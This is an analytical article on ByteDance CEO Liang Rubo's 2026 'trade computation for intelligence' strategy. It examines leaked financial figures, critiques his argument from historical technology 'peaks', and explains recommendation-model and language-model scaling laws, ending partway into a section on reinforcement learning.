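# Liang Rubo's 2026 strategy for ByteDance: turning compute into intelligence

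## ByteDance, its AI products and how its finances become known

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company headquartered in Beijing. It runs the short-video app Douyin in mainland China and its sister app TikTok abroad, and makes its money mainly from advertising and shopping in the two apps. On 29 January 2026 its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the company's task was to turn computing power into machine intelligence. In April the press discussed that aim alongside reports that ByteDance's net profit for 2025 had fallen by more than 70%. One of its executives attributed the fall largely to accounting.

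ByteDance's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $120 billion, roughly 30% more than a year earlier, according to *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Douyin still earned most of that. Sales abroad, mainly from TikTok, made up more than 30% of the total, up from 25% in 2024.

### Liang Rubo and Zhang Yiming

Zhang Yiming and Liang, friends since university, founded ByteDance in March 2012. Zhang ran it for nine years, then announced in *A Letter From Yiming* (2021) that he was handing over to Liang. Liang was then head of human resources. He had earlier led research and development, as well as Lark, the company's workplace app for chat, documents and meetings (called Feishu in China). Zhang recalled that in the early days Liang finished Zhang's code and bought and installed the servers.

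In the letter, Zhang wrote that he had followed machine learning closely until 2017, had made little progress with it since, and sometimes struggled to keep up in technology meetings. Other firms began building large language models during those years.

Zhang stayed involved in the company after giving up the post, and he still controls more than half of the votes. *Zhang Yiming Still Oversees ByteDance, Despite Stepping Back* (Osawa, 2021) reported that he had no management title or board seat but still joined executives' online meetings and group chats. His attention has since moved towards AI. In *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的*, the business writers 陈 and 阳 (2026) cite the state-backed news outlet The Paper for the claim that since the second half of 2025 he has regularly sat in on reviews by the core technical team of Seed, ByteDance's AI research division.

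Zhang also gives direction to Seed's researchers. In July 2026 he told them not to improve their models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. According to Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*, he asked them to "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals". TechNode (2026) notes that nobody reported a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

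The claim that Zhang gives half his working time to Seed is more striking but has weaker support. The investor Xu Xin made it on a podcast while urging another founder to spend less time on daily management, and 钛媒体's commentary *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？* is based on that remark. The proportion is probably best treated as anecdotal. Still, the regular reviews and the July instruction also suggest that Zhang is closely involved in Seed, which makes it hard to treat the 2026 strategy as Liang's alone.

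### The January 2024 meeting

On 30 January 2024, two years before he made AI the company's task, Liang told an all-staff meeting online that ByteDance had nearly missed AI. ByteDance posted excerpts itself, so his remarks are better documented than most of what outsiders know about the company.

Liang's main evidence was that GPT, the line of OpenAI language models that led to ChatGPT, did not come up in ByteDance's half-yearly technology reviews until 2023, although OpenAI, an American company, had released the first GPT in 2018. He said the companies with the better models had started between 2018 and 2021. Ye also reports, in *TikTok owner ByteDance’s chief warns against mediocrity as AI brings disruption*, that Liang praised start-up teams that spot new projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and immediately pursue a partnership or purchase.

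The wording of Liang's complaint changed as the press repeated it. Lim (2024), in *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave*, writes that Liang complained that staff only began to talk about *ChatGPT* in 2023. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so that would make the company a few months late. Ye's version would make it about five years late, and is the only one that fits what Liang went on to say about 2018 to 2021.

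Most of the speech was about management. Liang feared that ByteDance was becoming mediocre, by which he meant slow, inefficient and content with low standards. He described a job that a team first estimated at 1,000 working days but that, after a closer look, needed 15. The staff had grown from 10,000 to more than 100,000 between 2019 and 2021, and Lv (2024), in *ByteDance Is Becoming Mediocre, CEO Says*, reports Liang's estimate that efficiency had dropped by 30% compared with other teams. Liang had already made slimming the organisation one of his goals in 2022, as 陈 and 阳 recount.

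In 2024, then, Liang treated the late start on AI as a symptom of ByteDance's size. His goals for that year were a stronger sense of crisis, more entrepreneurial spirit, social responsibility and a focus on a few key businesses. They support this reading because, as reported, he did not name AI in any of them. Feng, in *ByteDance CEO wants to whip employees into shape*, gives much the same list, citing a person who attended.

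Liang's criticism also deserves somewhat less weight because scolding the staff was common among Chinese technology bosses that winter. Lim notes that Pony Ma of Tencent had told employees in the same week that its games business "achieved nothing" the year before, and that the founders of Alibaba and JD.com had also issued warnings. But Liang repeated his particular complaint to staff on 13 February 2025, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that compared well with leading ones at much lower cost.

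### The AI products, and what they run on

Seed builds the models behind ByteDance's AI products. Wu Yonghui joined in February 2025, after 17 years at Google, to lead its basic research, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). Seed is small for its importance, with a little over 200 permanent staff in 2024 and over 300 in 2025, according to 钛媒体. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* reports that in October 2026 Seed was planning a department to keep increasingly autonomous models within human intentions and safety limits, the first of its kind at a leading Chinese AI laboratory.

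Doubao is both an AI assistant app and the family of models that ByteDance sells to businesses. ByteDance launched the app in China in August 2023, and it had 382 million monthly users by June 2026. The app's international version is called Dola. Seedance is a separate family of models that generate video. Version 2.0 came out in February 2026, and version 2.5 was out by that August.

Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business, which rents computing capacity to other companies and charges them to use ByteDance's models. On 30 July 2026 ByteDance moved Lark's product team into Doubao's and combined Lark's sales and customer staff with Volcano Engine. A week later Liang told employees he hoped Doubao would become a "trunk" business like Douyin, big enough to help the others grow.

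All of these products use compute, which means the processing work that chips do or their capacity to do it. A model needs compute for both training and inference. In training, chips process huge amounts of text, images or video and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. In inference, chips run the finished model, for example to answer a question someone asks Doubao.

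A company pays for a training run once, however many people later use the model, but it pays for inference on every request. A free assistant therefore costs more to run as more people use it.

Model use is measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text, image or sound that a model reads or produces. A short word may be one token and a long word several. Providers generally charge business customers by the token. ByteDance said its Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day by June 2026.

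### Profit, cash and a server bought for 100

Compute is expensive, and the way accounts record its cost can be misleading. For example, a hypothetical firm buys a server for 100 and expects it to last five years. Customers pay 80 a year to use the server, which is the firm's revenue, or income before costs. The firm spends 30 a year on wages and electricity.

The 100 is capital expenditure, money spent on a lasting asset. The firm spreads this cost over the server's five-year life, charging 20 a year against profit. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Operating profit, what the business earns from its activities, is then 80 minus 30 minus 20, or 30. In the first year, the firm receives 80 and pays out 130, so its cash falls by 50 even though it reports a profit of 30.

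Net profit is what remains after tax and every other gain or loss. With operating profit of 30 and tax of 6, net profit is 24. If accounting rules then make the firm record a loss of 18 because something it owns or owes has changed in value, and tax stays the same, net profit falls by three-quarters, to 6. Operating profit is still 30, no extra cash has left the firm, and the server does as much work as before.

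Depreciation also builds up. If the firm buys an identical server every year, it spends 100 a year, but its depreciation charge rises from 20 in the first year to 40 in the second and 100 in the fifth. A burst of spending on chips therefore reduces cash immediately but reduces profit mostly in later years. Anyone who blames a bad year's profit on that year's purchases has to check how much of their cost the firm had charged against profit by then.

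### Where the numbers come from

Such a check is routine for a listed company, which must publish audited accounts with notes explaining each charge. ByteDance is private and publishes no full accounts. It has also disclosed little about simpler matters, such as its ownership and structure. The Wire China's *Who Really Owns ByteDance* (2020) noted that there was no public list of the company's current shareholders. In 2023, ByteDance put a chart of its corporate structure on its website, which Fortune (2023) described as apparently the first public overview in several years. The company had removed the previous one in early 2021.

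The way ByteDance's finances become known is unlikely to change soon. In November 2026 the company proposed delaying its stock-market listing until December 2030, or else letting outside shareholders cash in their stakes by then. This news came out in the usual way, through people who had seen the offer and told Bloomberg. ByteDance declined to comment, and other agencies repeated the story, including the Russian agency ПРАЙМ in *Bloomberg* (2026).

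Nearly every financial figure for ByteDance comes from unnamed people, papers sent to shareholders or an executive's post, and is then repeated elsewhere. For example, The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, which covers the first half of 2026, relies on "three people with knowledge of the financial results". Three sources are better than one, but all three may have seen the same document, which readers cannot see.

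TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) and the article in 信報 both repeat The Information's figures, so the three reports amount to one piece of evidence. The Information gave the fall in net profit as a single-digit percentage, but TechNode's summary gives only the $20 billion result, so its readers can't tell how large the fall was.

Revenue of $120 billion after growth of 30% implies about $92 billion for the first half of 2025, which is consistent with the total of about $200 billion that 信報 gives for that year. But both figures appear in the same newspaper report, and their consistency is not a substitute for an audit.

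When ByteDance releases figures itself, their source is known, but the company chooses which ones to release. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, calls the company's roughly $4 billion a year from AI the most that any Chinese firm has disclosed. According to 陈 and 阳, the number is an internal estimate that scales up average use in July 2026 to a full year. ByteDance was therefore selling AI at a rate of about $330 million a month, but had not taken in $4 billion. The estimate does not cover costs. The figure of 382 million monthly Doubao users comes from an outside firm, QuestMobile.

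Even valuations of the whole company vary by source. Caixin put it at $550 billion in March 2026. In September 信報 quoted an estimate of about $630 billion from CapLight, a firm that tracks private share trades. Two months later ByteDance was offering to buy back up to $6 billion of its stock at a price that valued the company at $400 billion. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a buyer's offer and an estimate from scattered trades measure different things.

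Revenue is the most reliable of the leaked figures, at least for its rough size and direction, because there are fewer ways to define it. Net profit is the least reliable, as the invented firm's loss of 18 suggests. 信報 reports that net profit rose by 27% in 2025, to $42 billion, which conflicts with the reported fall of more than 70%. The gap is far too wide to be due to rounding, so either one of the figures is wrong or they are based on different definitions of profit.

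## What Liang Rubo told staff, and how his argument runs

As it had in 2024, ByteDance itself published parts of Liang's speech of 29 January 2026. The extracts appeared that day on an official company account called "Byte Style", according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance CEO Zhang Yiming* (2026). That short English item wrongly attributes the speech to Zhang, who had stepped down as CEO in 2021, and misnames the Doubao assistant "Douyin". *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026) gives a far fuller account. Liang may well have made other remarks that the company did not publish.

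### The meeting of 29 January 2026

Liang began by reviewing 2025. He ranked ByteDance's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products, among the best in China, and its image and video models among the best in the world. He said Doubao had gained users quickly and become better to use, but still trailed the world's leading assistants.

He then explained the company's keyword for 2026, 勇攀高峰. The phrase means climbing high peaks bravely, and Sun translates it as "Scaling New Heights". Liang uses "peak" to mean a rare and very large technological opportunity, such as the PC, the web or the smartphone. He said the AI era offered many important opportunities and that ByteDance should go after the most important ones and "climb the highest peak". 快科技's *字节跳动梁汝波：攀登AI高峰是字节当下最重要的事情* (2026) quotes him naming the Doubao/Dola assistant app ("豆包/Dola助手应用") as that peak for the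 short term.

The near-term peak was therefore a consumer product, not a scientific goal such as human-level AI. But Liang added that the most important thing was for ByteDance's models to reach the front of the industry, presumably because an assistant can't be much better than the model it runs on. He also wanted the company's existing products to work together through the assistant.

Liang's case for assistants was that people kept finding new uses for them. When ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, people mostly used it to draft text or answer questions they might have typed into a search engine. Since then, assistants had also begun to generate and edit images and write programs. Liang admitted that some of these features were immature but thought their practical value was already clear.

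The second front was Model-as-a-Service (MaaS), selling the use of a model over the network, which had been Volcano Engine's fastest-growing business over the past year. Liang also argued that ByteDance's models would become more comprehensive only if the company did well with both consumers and businesses. That is plausible, since a bank's programmers and a teenager with a phone expose different weaknesses in a model. But "only" is too strong, because Anthropic, an American developer that earns most of its money from business customers, has built some of the best models without a consumer app on Doubao's scale.

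Liang concluded from this that ByteDance needed more "talent density", a higher proportion of very able people, and would pay to get it. It also needed a world-class level of public trust, because it hoped to provide more basic services. He asked staff to take the concerns of regulators and the public seriously, protect users' data and privacy, and be humble in dealings with other companies. He also wanted ByteDance to stay focused, make its businesses work together, invest more efficiently and keep the spirit of a start-up.

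Much of this repeated Liang's goals for 2024, which included start-up spirit, a focus on a few priorities and the community's trust, according to TechNode (2024). He had wanted these to counter mediocrity, but in 2026 he asked for the same discipline in order to win.

### The argument from peaks

Liang took his main argument for the keyword from the past 50 years of computing. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

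1. A peak comes along every 15 to 20 years. Microsoft succeeded by seizing the PC, Google the web and Apple the smartphone.
2. Each peak is higher than the last, and AI is at least on a par with the PC and the internet.
3. Few companies get the chance to take part in a new peak, and those that climbed the previous one often have a better chance than others.
4. The time available for reaching the top is shrinking. Competition over the PC lasted more than a decade, but the iPhone came out in 2007 and by 2011 it was clear that mobile belonged to the iPhone and Android.
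5. A company that wants the next peak must therefore commit early and heavily.

In Sun's account, Liang does not state the last step as a conclusion, but it connects the history to the rest of the speech. Without it, the examples of Microsoft and Apple give ByteDance no reason to hire more people, drop other projects or buy more chips.

### How well the history fits

The peaks roughly fit a spacing of 15 to 20 years if one chooses favorable dates. Three such gaps total 45 to 60 years. The Altair 8800, a hobbyist kit that started the personal-computer trade, went on sale in 1975, and ChatGPT followed 47 years later. Counting from the IBM PC of 1981 instead gives 41 years, an average gap of less than 14.

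A bigger difficulty is that Liang drew up his list knowing how each contest had ended. The list leaves out cloud computing, which Amazon began to sell in 2006 and which would put two peaks about a year apart. It also leaves out the technologies that companies mistook for peaks. ByteDance made such a bet in 2021, when it bought the virtual-reality headset maker Pico, and it cut the business back heavily two years later. Liang is surely right that industry-wide shifts are rare, but their past timing doesn't help anyone recognise the next one.

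Whether each peak is higher than the last depends on the measure. The peaks do rise by number of users, since far more people own a smartphone than ever owned a PC. Profits are harder to compare because later peaks build on earlier ones. For example, Google makes much of its money on phones, but from a search business it built for the web. Nobody can measure AI's peak yet, so Liang's claim about it is a forecast.

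Liang cited Apple and Google as companies that went from one peak to another. Apple began with PCs and Google with the web, and both won in mobile. He thought both were well placed in AI, especially Google. The case for Google is strong because it had its own research laboratories, chips and data centres, and billions of people already used its products. Apple is a weaker example because it postponed the main upgrade of its assistant, Siri, in 2025 and agreed to build on Google's models in January 2026.

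Microsoft is the obvious opposing case. It dominated the PC era more completely than any other company and sold software for pocket computers and phones years before the iPhone, yet it failed in mobile. It bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote down the purchase by $7.6 billion a year later. Similarly, IBM dominated large computers and set the standard for the PC in 1981, then lost control of it to Microsoft and Intel.

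Newcomers have also done well at every peak except perhaps mobile. Microsoft and Apple were start-ups when they entered the PC business, as were Google on the web and OpenAI in AI. ByteDance's own history also counts against Liang's argument, since Yicai Global reports that he admitted AI start-ups saw the opportunity in language models sooner. Success at one peak gives a company money, users and engineers for the next, but it doesn't ensure that the company notices the next one in time. Liang claims only that earlier winners "often" have a better chance, which is consistent with these cases but doesn't justify confidence that ByteDance will be one of them.

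The claim that the window is shrinking has the least evidence, since Liang compared only two contests. His end date for mobile is reasonable, because in February 2011 Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, gave up on its own smartphone system, and the iPhone and Android were pulling ahead of other smartphones.

Most of the shrinkage disappears if the PC and mobile contests are dated consistently. Liang starts the mobile contest with the iPhone, the first product to show what most smartphones would become, and so leaves out a decade of devices from Palm, Nokia, BlackBerry and Microsoft. If the PC contest likewise starts with IBM's machine of 1981, Microsoft's operating system was ahead within about five years. The PC contest took "more than a decade" only if one includes the hobbyist machines of the 1970s or the later years in which Microsoft extended its lead. If the mobile contest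 starts with the pioneers of the 1990s, it also took more than a decade.

Liang gave no figure for the web, and its history could support either view. Microsoft overtook Netscape, the first leading browser company, in about four years. But Google started in 1998, several years after the first popular search engines, and still overtook them.

By 2011 the window had closed for new phone operating systems, but not for new apps. ByteDance was founded in 2012, after the point when Liang thinks mobile was decided. It launched Douyin in 2016 and became one of the biggest winners of the mobile era through its apps.

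Much therefore depends on whether an AI assistant is more like an operating system or an app. If people reach shops, maps and documents through a single assistant, the contest could end early and the winner could be hard to dislodge. If they change assistants as easily as they open a different video app, a good latecomer still has a chance. Liang's wish to connect ByteDance's products through Doubao suggests that he expects assistants to be closer to an operating system. He did not argue for that expectation in the published parts of the speech, and the claim about the window is hard to assess without such an argument.

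The mobile timetable would also have been uncomfortable for ByteDance, because four years from ChatGPT's release ended in November 2026 and more than three of them had passed when Liang spoke. Yet in June he described the AI industry as still at an early stage, according to *梁汝波：字节跳动2026年将“攀登AI高峰”* (王, 2026).

Liang's three finished contests and one unfinished one show that an earlier winner can win again, as Apple and Google did, or fail to, as Microsoft did. They are too few to give odds or establish a trend. Any two contests of unequal length will look like a trend, but if length were random, the later one would be shorter half the time. Three peaks of different heights would be in rising order by chance one time in six. Liang also chose his examples from among the winners. To know whether past success helps, one would have to count all the earlier winners that tried again, including those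 nobody now remembers as contenders.

This may not matter much in a speech meant to persuade staff to concentrate on one thing. Liang's better evidence was that within about three years of ChatGPT's release, people were using assistants for programming and image editing as well as to answer questions. That supports a large investment in AI whether or not peaks arrive on schedule.

### From a short window to an early commitment

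Even if the window is short, a company shouldn't necessarily commit early and heavily, because a short window makes waiting riskier without making it any less damaging to back the wrong thing.

Suppose a firm can pay 20 now to pursue an opportunity that has an even chance of being real, or wait until it knows. Winning is worth 100. If the opportunity is real, the firm has an 80% chance of winning if it starts now and a 50% chance if it waits. Starting now has an expected value of 20, which is half of 80, or 40, minus the 20 it pays either way. If the firm waits, it pays only if the opportunity is real. It then expects to gain 50 minus 20, or 30, and there is an even chance of that, so waiting is worth 15 and the firm should start now.

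If the price is 40 instead of 20, waiting becomes the better choice, because starting now is worth nothing on average while waiting is worth 5. A shorter window would favour starting now by reducing the late starter's 50%, but a heavier commitment makes a mistake more expensive. The short window therefore supports committing early more than it supports committing heavily.

By January 2026 few people in the industry doubted that AI was a real opportunity, so an even chance is too pessimistic for AI as a whole, though perhaps not for a particular product. ByteDance had to bet that an assistant app was the product to win. MaaS can be seen as a partial hedge, since ByteDance would still earn money from its models if people preferred other companies' assistants.

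The historical cases don't favour early movers much either. Microsoft was early in mobile and lost. Apple launched the Newton, a handheld computer, in 1993 and dropped it five years later. In 2005 Google bought the small company that was developing Android, but the first Android phone went on sale more than a year after the iPhone. The winners in mobile moved fast, but only after it was clear what a smartphone should be.

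ByteDance had already missed the chance to start early. By Liang's own account, the leading start-ups began work two to five years before the company started discussing GPT. In 2026 his argument could at most recommend a heavy commitment to make up for a late one, and he would have to show that spending can make up for lost time. Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) reports that he told staff in August that ByteDance was ready to give up its short-term standing in the model race to build a stronger technical base. That policy is reasonable if the contest will be long, but it fits poorly with a window that is closing faster than the one for mobile did, unless Liang thinks that only the contest for users is urgent and that model quality can catch up later.

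### How large Liang said AI was

Liang's estimate of AI's importance grew during 2026, but the press attributed a stronger view to him before he expressed it. In Sun's account of the January meeting, AI is "at least on par" with the PC and internet eras. In April, *ByteDance's Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (Lv, 2026) reported that Liang had told the same meeting that AI was "a larger core opportunity" than personal computers and the web.

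When Liang spoke about AI specifically, he made the weaker claim, and he repeated it a few months later. Lv's version still has some basis. If each peak is higher than the last and AI is the newest, AI must be higher than both the PC and the web. A reporter could easily have drawn that conclusion from Liang's remarks, or a translator could have merged two of them.

Liang spoke by video at Volcano Engine's FORCE conference on 23 June. 上海证券报's *时隔四年，字节跳动新调整* (2026), which calls this his first public account of ByteDance's AI strategy, quotes him as saying "AI至少是不亚于前几次的变革" (AI is at least no less of a transformation than the earlier ones), by which he meant the PC, the web and mobile. 财闻's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：收缩业务宽度，全面聚焦AI，“勇攀AI高峰”成年度关键词* (2026) has nearly the same words, and 王 paraphrases him as calling AI's effect on industry comparable (堪比) to theirs. None of the three reports him calling AI a larger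 transformation.

At a conference for Lark's customers on 15 September, Liang said the AI peak was far higher than the previous three, according to 财联社's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：过去50年IT领域共出现四次发展高峰，AI高峰远超前三次* (2026). 钛媒体's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后，将加大企业市场投入* (2026) and Yicai's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026) also report that he ranked AI above the others. The claim that he called AI "bigger" than the PC or the web is therefore true of September, but for January it relies on a paraphrase that a more detailed account, written the day after the meeting, does not support.

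The change may reflect what Liang had seen in between. 陈 and 阳 report that in August he told staff that AI had progressed faster than he expected in work tasks and that business customers had become more important. In September he said that AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps with limited supervision, had become usable. A wish to impress customers explains the change less well, because the June audience consisted of customers too. He offered no measure by which AI had gone from at least equal to far higher in under three months.

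Lv's wording has had more influence than it might have because it appeared in an article about the fall in ByteDance's profit. Lv goes from the fall in profit to the cost of computing and then to Liang's remark, so a reader could easily take the remark as Liang's defence of the result. But the connection to profit is Lv's. Liang had made the remark nearly twelve weeks earlier, and Sun's account contains nothing about profit.

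In other respects, the June address repeated the January speech for a different audience. Liang again called climbing the AI peak the most important thing for ByteDance. He said the company had spent several years narrowing its range of businesses to concentrate on AI and, within AI, on better models. He had told staff that the near-term peak was the assistant app, but he told Volcano Engine's customers that MaaS was becoming one of ByteDance's basic businesses and promised firm, long-term investment in it. According to 财闻, he also said that serving MaaS customers well was an important sign of having built good models.

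He also carried over the demand for trust in a more commercial form, telling the conference that customer trust and security was one of his own OKRs (objectives and key results, which many technology companies use to set goals). He credited a well-known film director, who is a customer, with the idea for a feature in the next version of Seedance that lets users preview a scene with plain 3D models before generating the video.

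### Trading computation for intelligence

Liang introduced the formula about compute in his January speech through the company's mission, 激发创造，丰富生活, or "inspire creativity, enrich life". He said that computing power kept growing and getting cheaper, as Moore's law describes, so the industry could use more of it to give people a better experience. ByteDance had already done this with its recommendation systems, which show every user a different feed at each refresh. This took a great deal of compute, but the company persisted because people liked the result, which served the mission.

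Liang said breakthroughs in AI had now made "trading computation for intelligence" possible, and that ByteDance would use that intelligence to improve people's creativity and experience. He said this approach had stayed the same as the company moved "from the recommendation era to the AI era".

Five months later, on the evening of 29 June, he put the idea in writing in a letter to all staff about the company's culture. 凤凰网科技's *梁汝波发全员邮件：字节时隔4年更新领导力原则* (2026) quotes it as "通过计算换智能，通过智能提升创造力和体验", which closely translates as "trade computation for intelligence, and use intelligence to improve creativity and experience". *字节CEO梁汝波发全员信：要求领导也要有实质产出* (杨, 2026) quotes the same words. The second half matches the company's mission almost term for term, with "creativity" corresponding to "inspire creativity" and "experience" to "enrich life".

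Liang had described this path in January, so 上海证券报 was wrong to report that the letter put it forward "for the first time". He claimed only that when ByteDance talked about its mission in the past, it had focused on inspiring, creating and enriching life, and had not emphasised the method.

The scope of the formula widened as Liang repeated it. In January, at least in Sun's English, he described trading computation for intelligence as something AI had only just made possible, and recommendation as an earlier case of using compute for a better experience. In the June letter, the whole formula covers both the recommendation era and the AI era. By August, according to *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会！* (李, 2026), Liang was applying it to all three of what he listed as ByteDance's core businesses: AI, information platforms and transaction services. Because the formula then covered online shops as well as language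 models, it no longer gave much reason to spend the money on AI in particular.

The claim of continuity has some merit, since a recommendation system and an AI assistant both use compute on each request, and the company bets that people will value the result enough to come back. But if ByteDance had always understood its method this way, it is odd that it only started discussing the GPT models, the clearest example of that method, in 2023. The formula is probably better understood as a description Liang arrived at afterwards than as what had guided the company. His admission that ByteDance had not emphasised it before supports this reading.

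The letter also updated ByteDance's leadership principles for the first time since 2022, bringing the language of peaks into how the company judges its staff. The ten new principles include 做有高度的事, roughly "do things that have height", and 敢于设定高目标, "dare to set high goals". 上海证券报 reports that ByteDance would apply them from the half-year performance reviews of 2026. Months earlier, in January, Liang had said he wanted the company to use its leadership principles more when assessing people.

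Two other English phrases for the strategy, "compute produces intelligence" and "core logic", have no equivalent in Liang's letter as 凤凰网科技 and 杨 report it. The closest phrase to "core logic" is 底层逻辑 ("underlying logic"), but it comes from a 上海证券报 reporter, who wrote in a comment on the letter that the formula confirmed the company's direction at that level.

"Compute produces intelligence" also changes the meaning. Liang's verb, 换, is the everyday word for exchanging one thing for another. "Produces" describes only what the technology does and leaves out that a company gives something up in an exchange, on terms that may be good or bad. Liang did not say, in January or in the quoted parts of the letter, how much compute ByteDance would have to use for a given improvement in its models.

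## How computing power is turned into machine intelligence

ByteDance's engineers have published some of the figures Liang left out on how much models improve with more computing power. Their longest record is in recommendation, which Liang uses as a precedent for AI. There, the company can test a larger model on real users and measure how they respond.

### A feed computed at each refresh

When someone refreshes Douyin, the app picks a few videos from a huge stock. Quick filters discard most of them. A ranking model then scores each remaining video using several hundred facts about it and the viewer, such as who made it and what the viewer has just watched. For many of these facts, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers it has learned for that particular user or video. A neural network combines the lists and estimates how likely the viewer is to finish the video or skip it, and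 the app shows the videos with the best scores. The process takes a fraction of a second and repeats at the next refresh, because the viewer has watched something else by then.

ByteDance worked hard to keep the models in its earlier systems up to date. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) described models of several terabytes, mostly embeddings, that kept learning from users' actions and sent the new values to the live service about once a minute. They measured ranking accuracy by AUC, roughly the chance that a model scores something the user will respond to above something the user won't. In a week-long live test on an advertising model, continuous learning improved AUC by 14% to 18% compared with batch training.

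In *RankMixer*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) then replaced a neural network of 16 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with one of about 1.1 billion, which needed about 20 times as many arithmetic operations. Over eight months of live tests, people served by the larger model used Douyin on 0.29% more days and spent 1.08% longer in it. Among people who seldom opened the app, the gains were 1.74% and 3.64%.

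The response time stayed at about 14 milliseconds. The old network used only 4.5% of the arithmetic its chips could do, because the chips spent most of their time waiting for data. The new design used 45%, a tenfold increase, and using less precise numbers doubled the chips' top speed. Together, these changes account for the factor of 20, so ByteDance got the extra arithmetic without a higher serving cost.

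Enlarging the old design would have achieved much less. In offline tests, a version of it with 3.6 times the operations improved AUC by 0.15%, while a RankMixer with 4.5 times the operations improved it by 0.64%. The billion-parameter RankMixer used nine times as many operations as that smaller one and raised the total gain to only 0.95%.

The next generation of ranking models showed the same pattern. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes models of up to 7 billion parameters in live use. Orders in Douyin's live-stream shopping rose by 1.66%, and the value of sales per person rose by 2.98%. In offline tests, however, using 12 times as many computing operations raised the gain over an older baseline only from 0.94% to 1.20%.

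These are ByteDance's own results, but the company had a financial reason to measure them properly. If time and spending are signs of a better experience, the results support Liang's claim that more compute can improve a product. However, people may also stay longer in an app because it is hard to put down. Predicting which video someone will finish is a narrow kind of intelligence, so these rates are a poor guide to what a language model needs.

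### Scaling laws

A language model gets most of its basic ability from pre-training, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss measures how bad these predictions are, and is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as model size, data or training compute grows, in some cases across a more than ten-million-fold range. They advised using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model and relatively little to train on more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model of 70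 billion parameters, with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

Hoffmann's group summed up the relationship in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by using too small a model, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can reduce.

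The compute C needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is roughly 6ND operations. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports how fast ByteDance trained a model of 175 billion parameters, and its figures imply 6.2 operations per parameter per token, close to the estimate of six.

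The numbers that Hoffmann's group first published for the formula were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They traced the error to rounding and to software that had stopped before it found the best fit. Their version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

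The corrected fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla, whereas the faulty numbers implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice. The exact shape of the curve is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that mostly predicts better, and on one set of training runs it cut the error of the farthest extrapolations about sixfold. Accurate extrapolation matters to a company that uses small runs to decide whether to pay for a huge one.

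### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer divides its compute optimally between model size and training text, both penalties shrink at the same rate. The reducible loss is then proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where the exponent is −0.178 with the corrected numbers. Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss (10^−0.178, or 66%, remains), and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

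The formula gives a loss of 1.974 for a model like Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 0.157 of that loss is reducible. Ten times the compute could train a model with about 228 billion parameters on 4.3 trillion tokens, which would lower the loss to 1.921. These losses are equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 7.2 and 6.8 equally likely next tokens, respectively.

Loss doesn't measure intelligence directly, and a small reduction in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss should have been only about 1% below Gopher's, yet it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. Small improvements can also matter a great deal in long tasks. An assistant that has to get 100 steps right finishes 37% of its tasks if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and 61% if it succeeds 99.5% of the time.

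Scaling laws give a developer good reason to expect that more compute will improve a model's predictions, and a way to estimate by how much. They don't show which abilities will improve or whether anyone will pay for them.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers now also use a great deal of compute after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the method prominent. Such models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and training can lead them to check and revise their work. Seed used the method to train *Seed1.5-Thinking*, a 2025 reasoning model that scored 86.7% on a well-known American mathematics contest, according to its technical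 report (2025).

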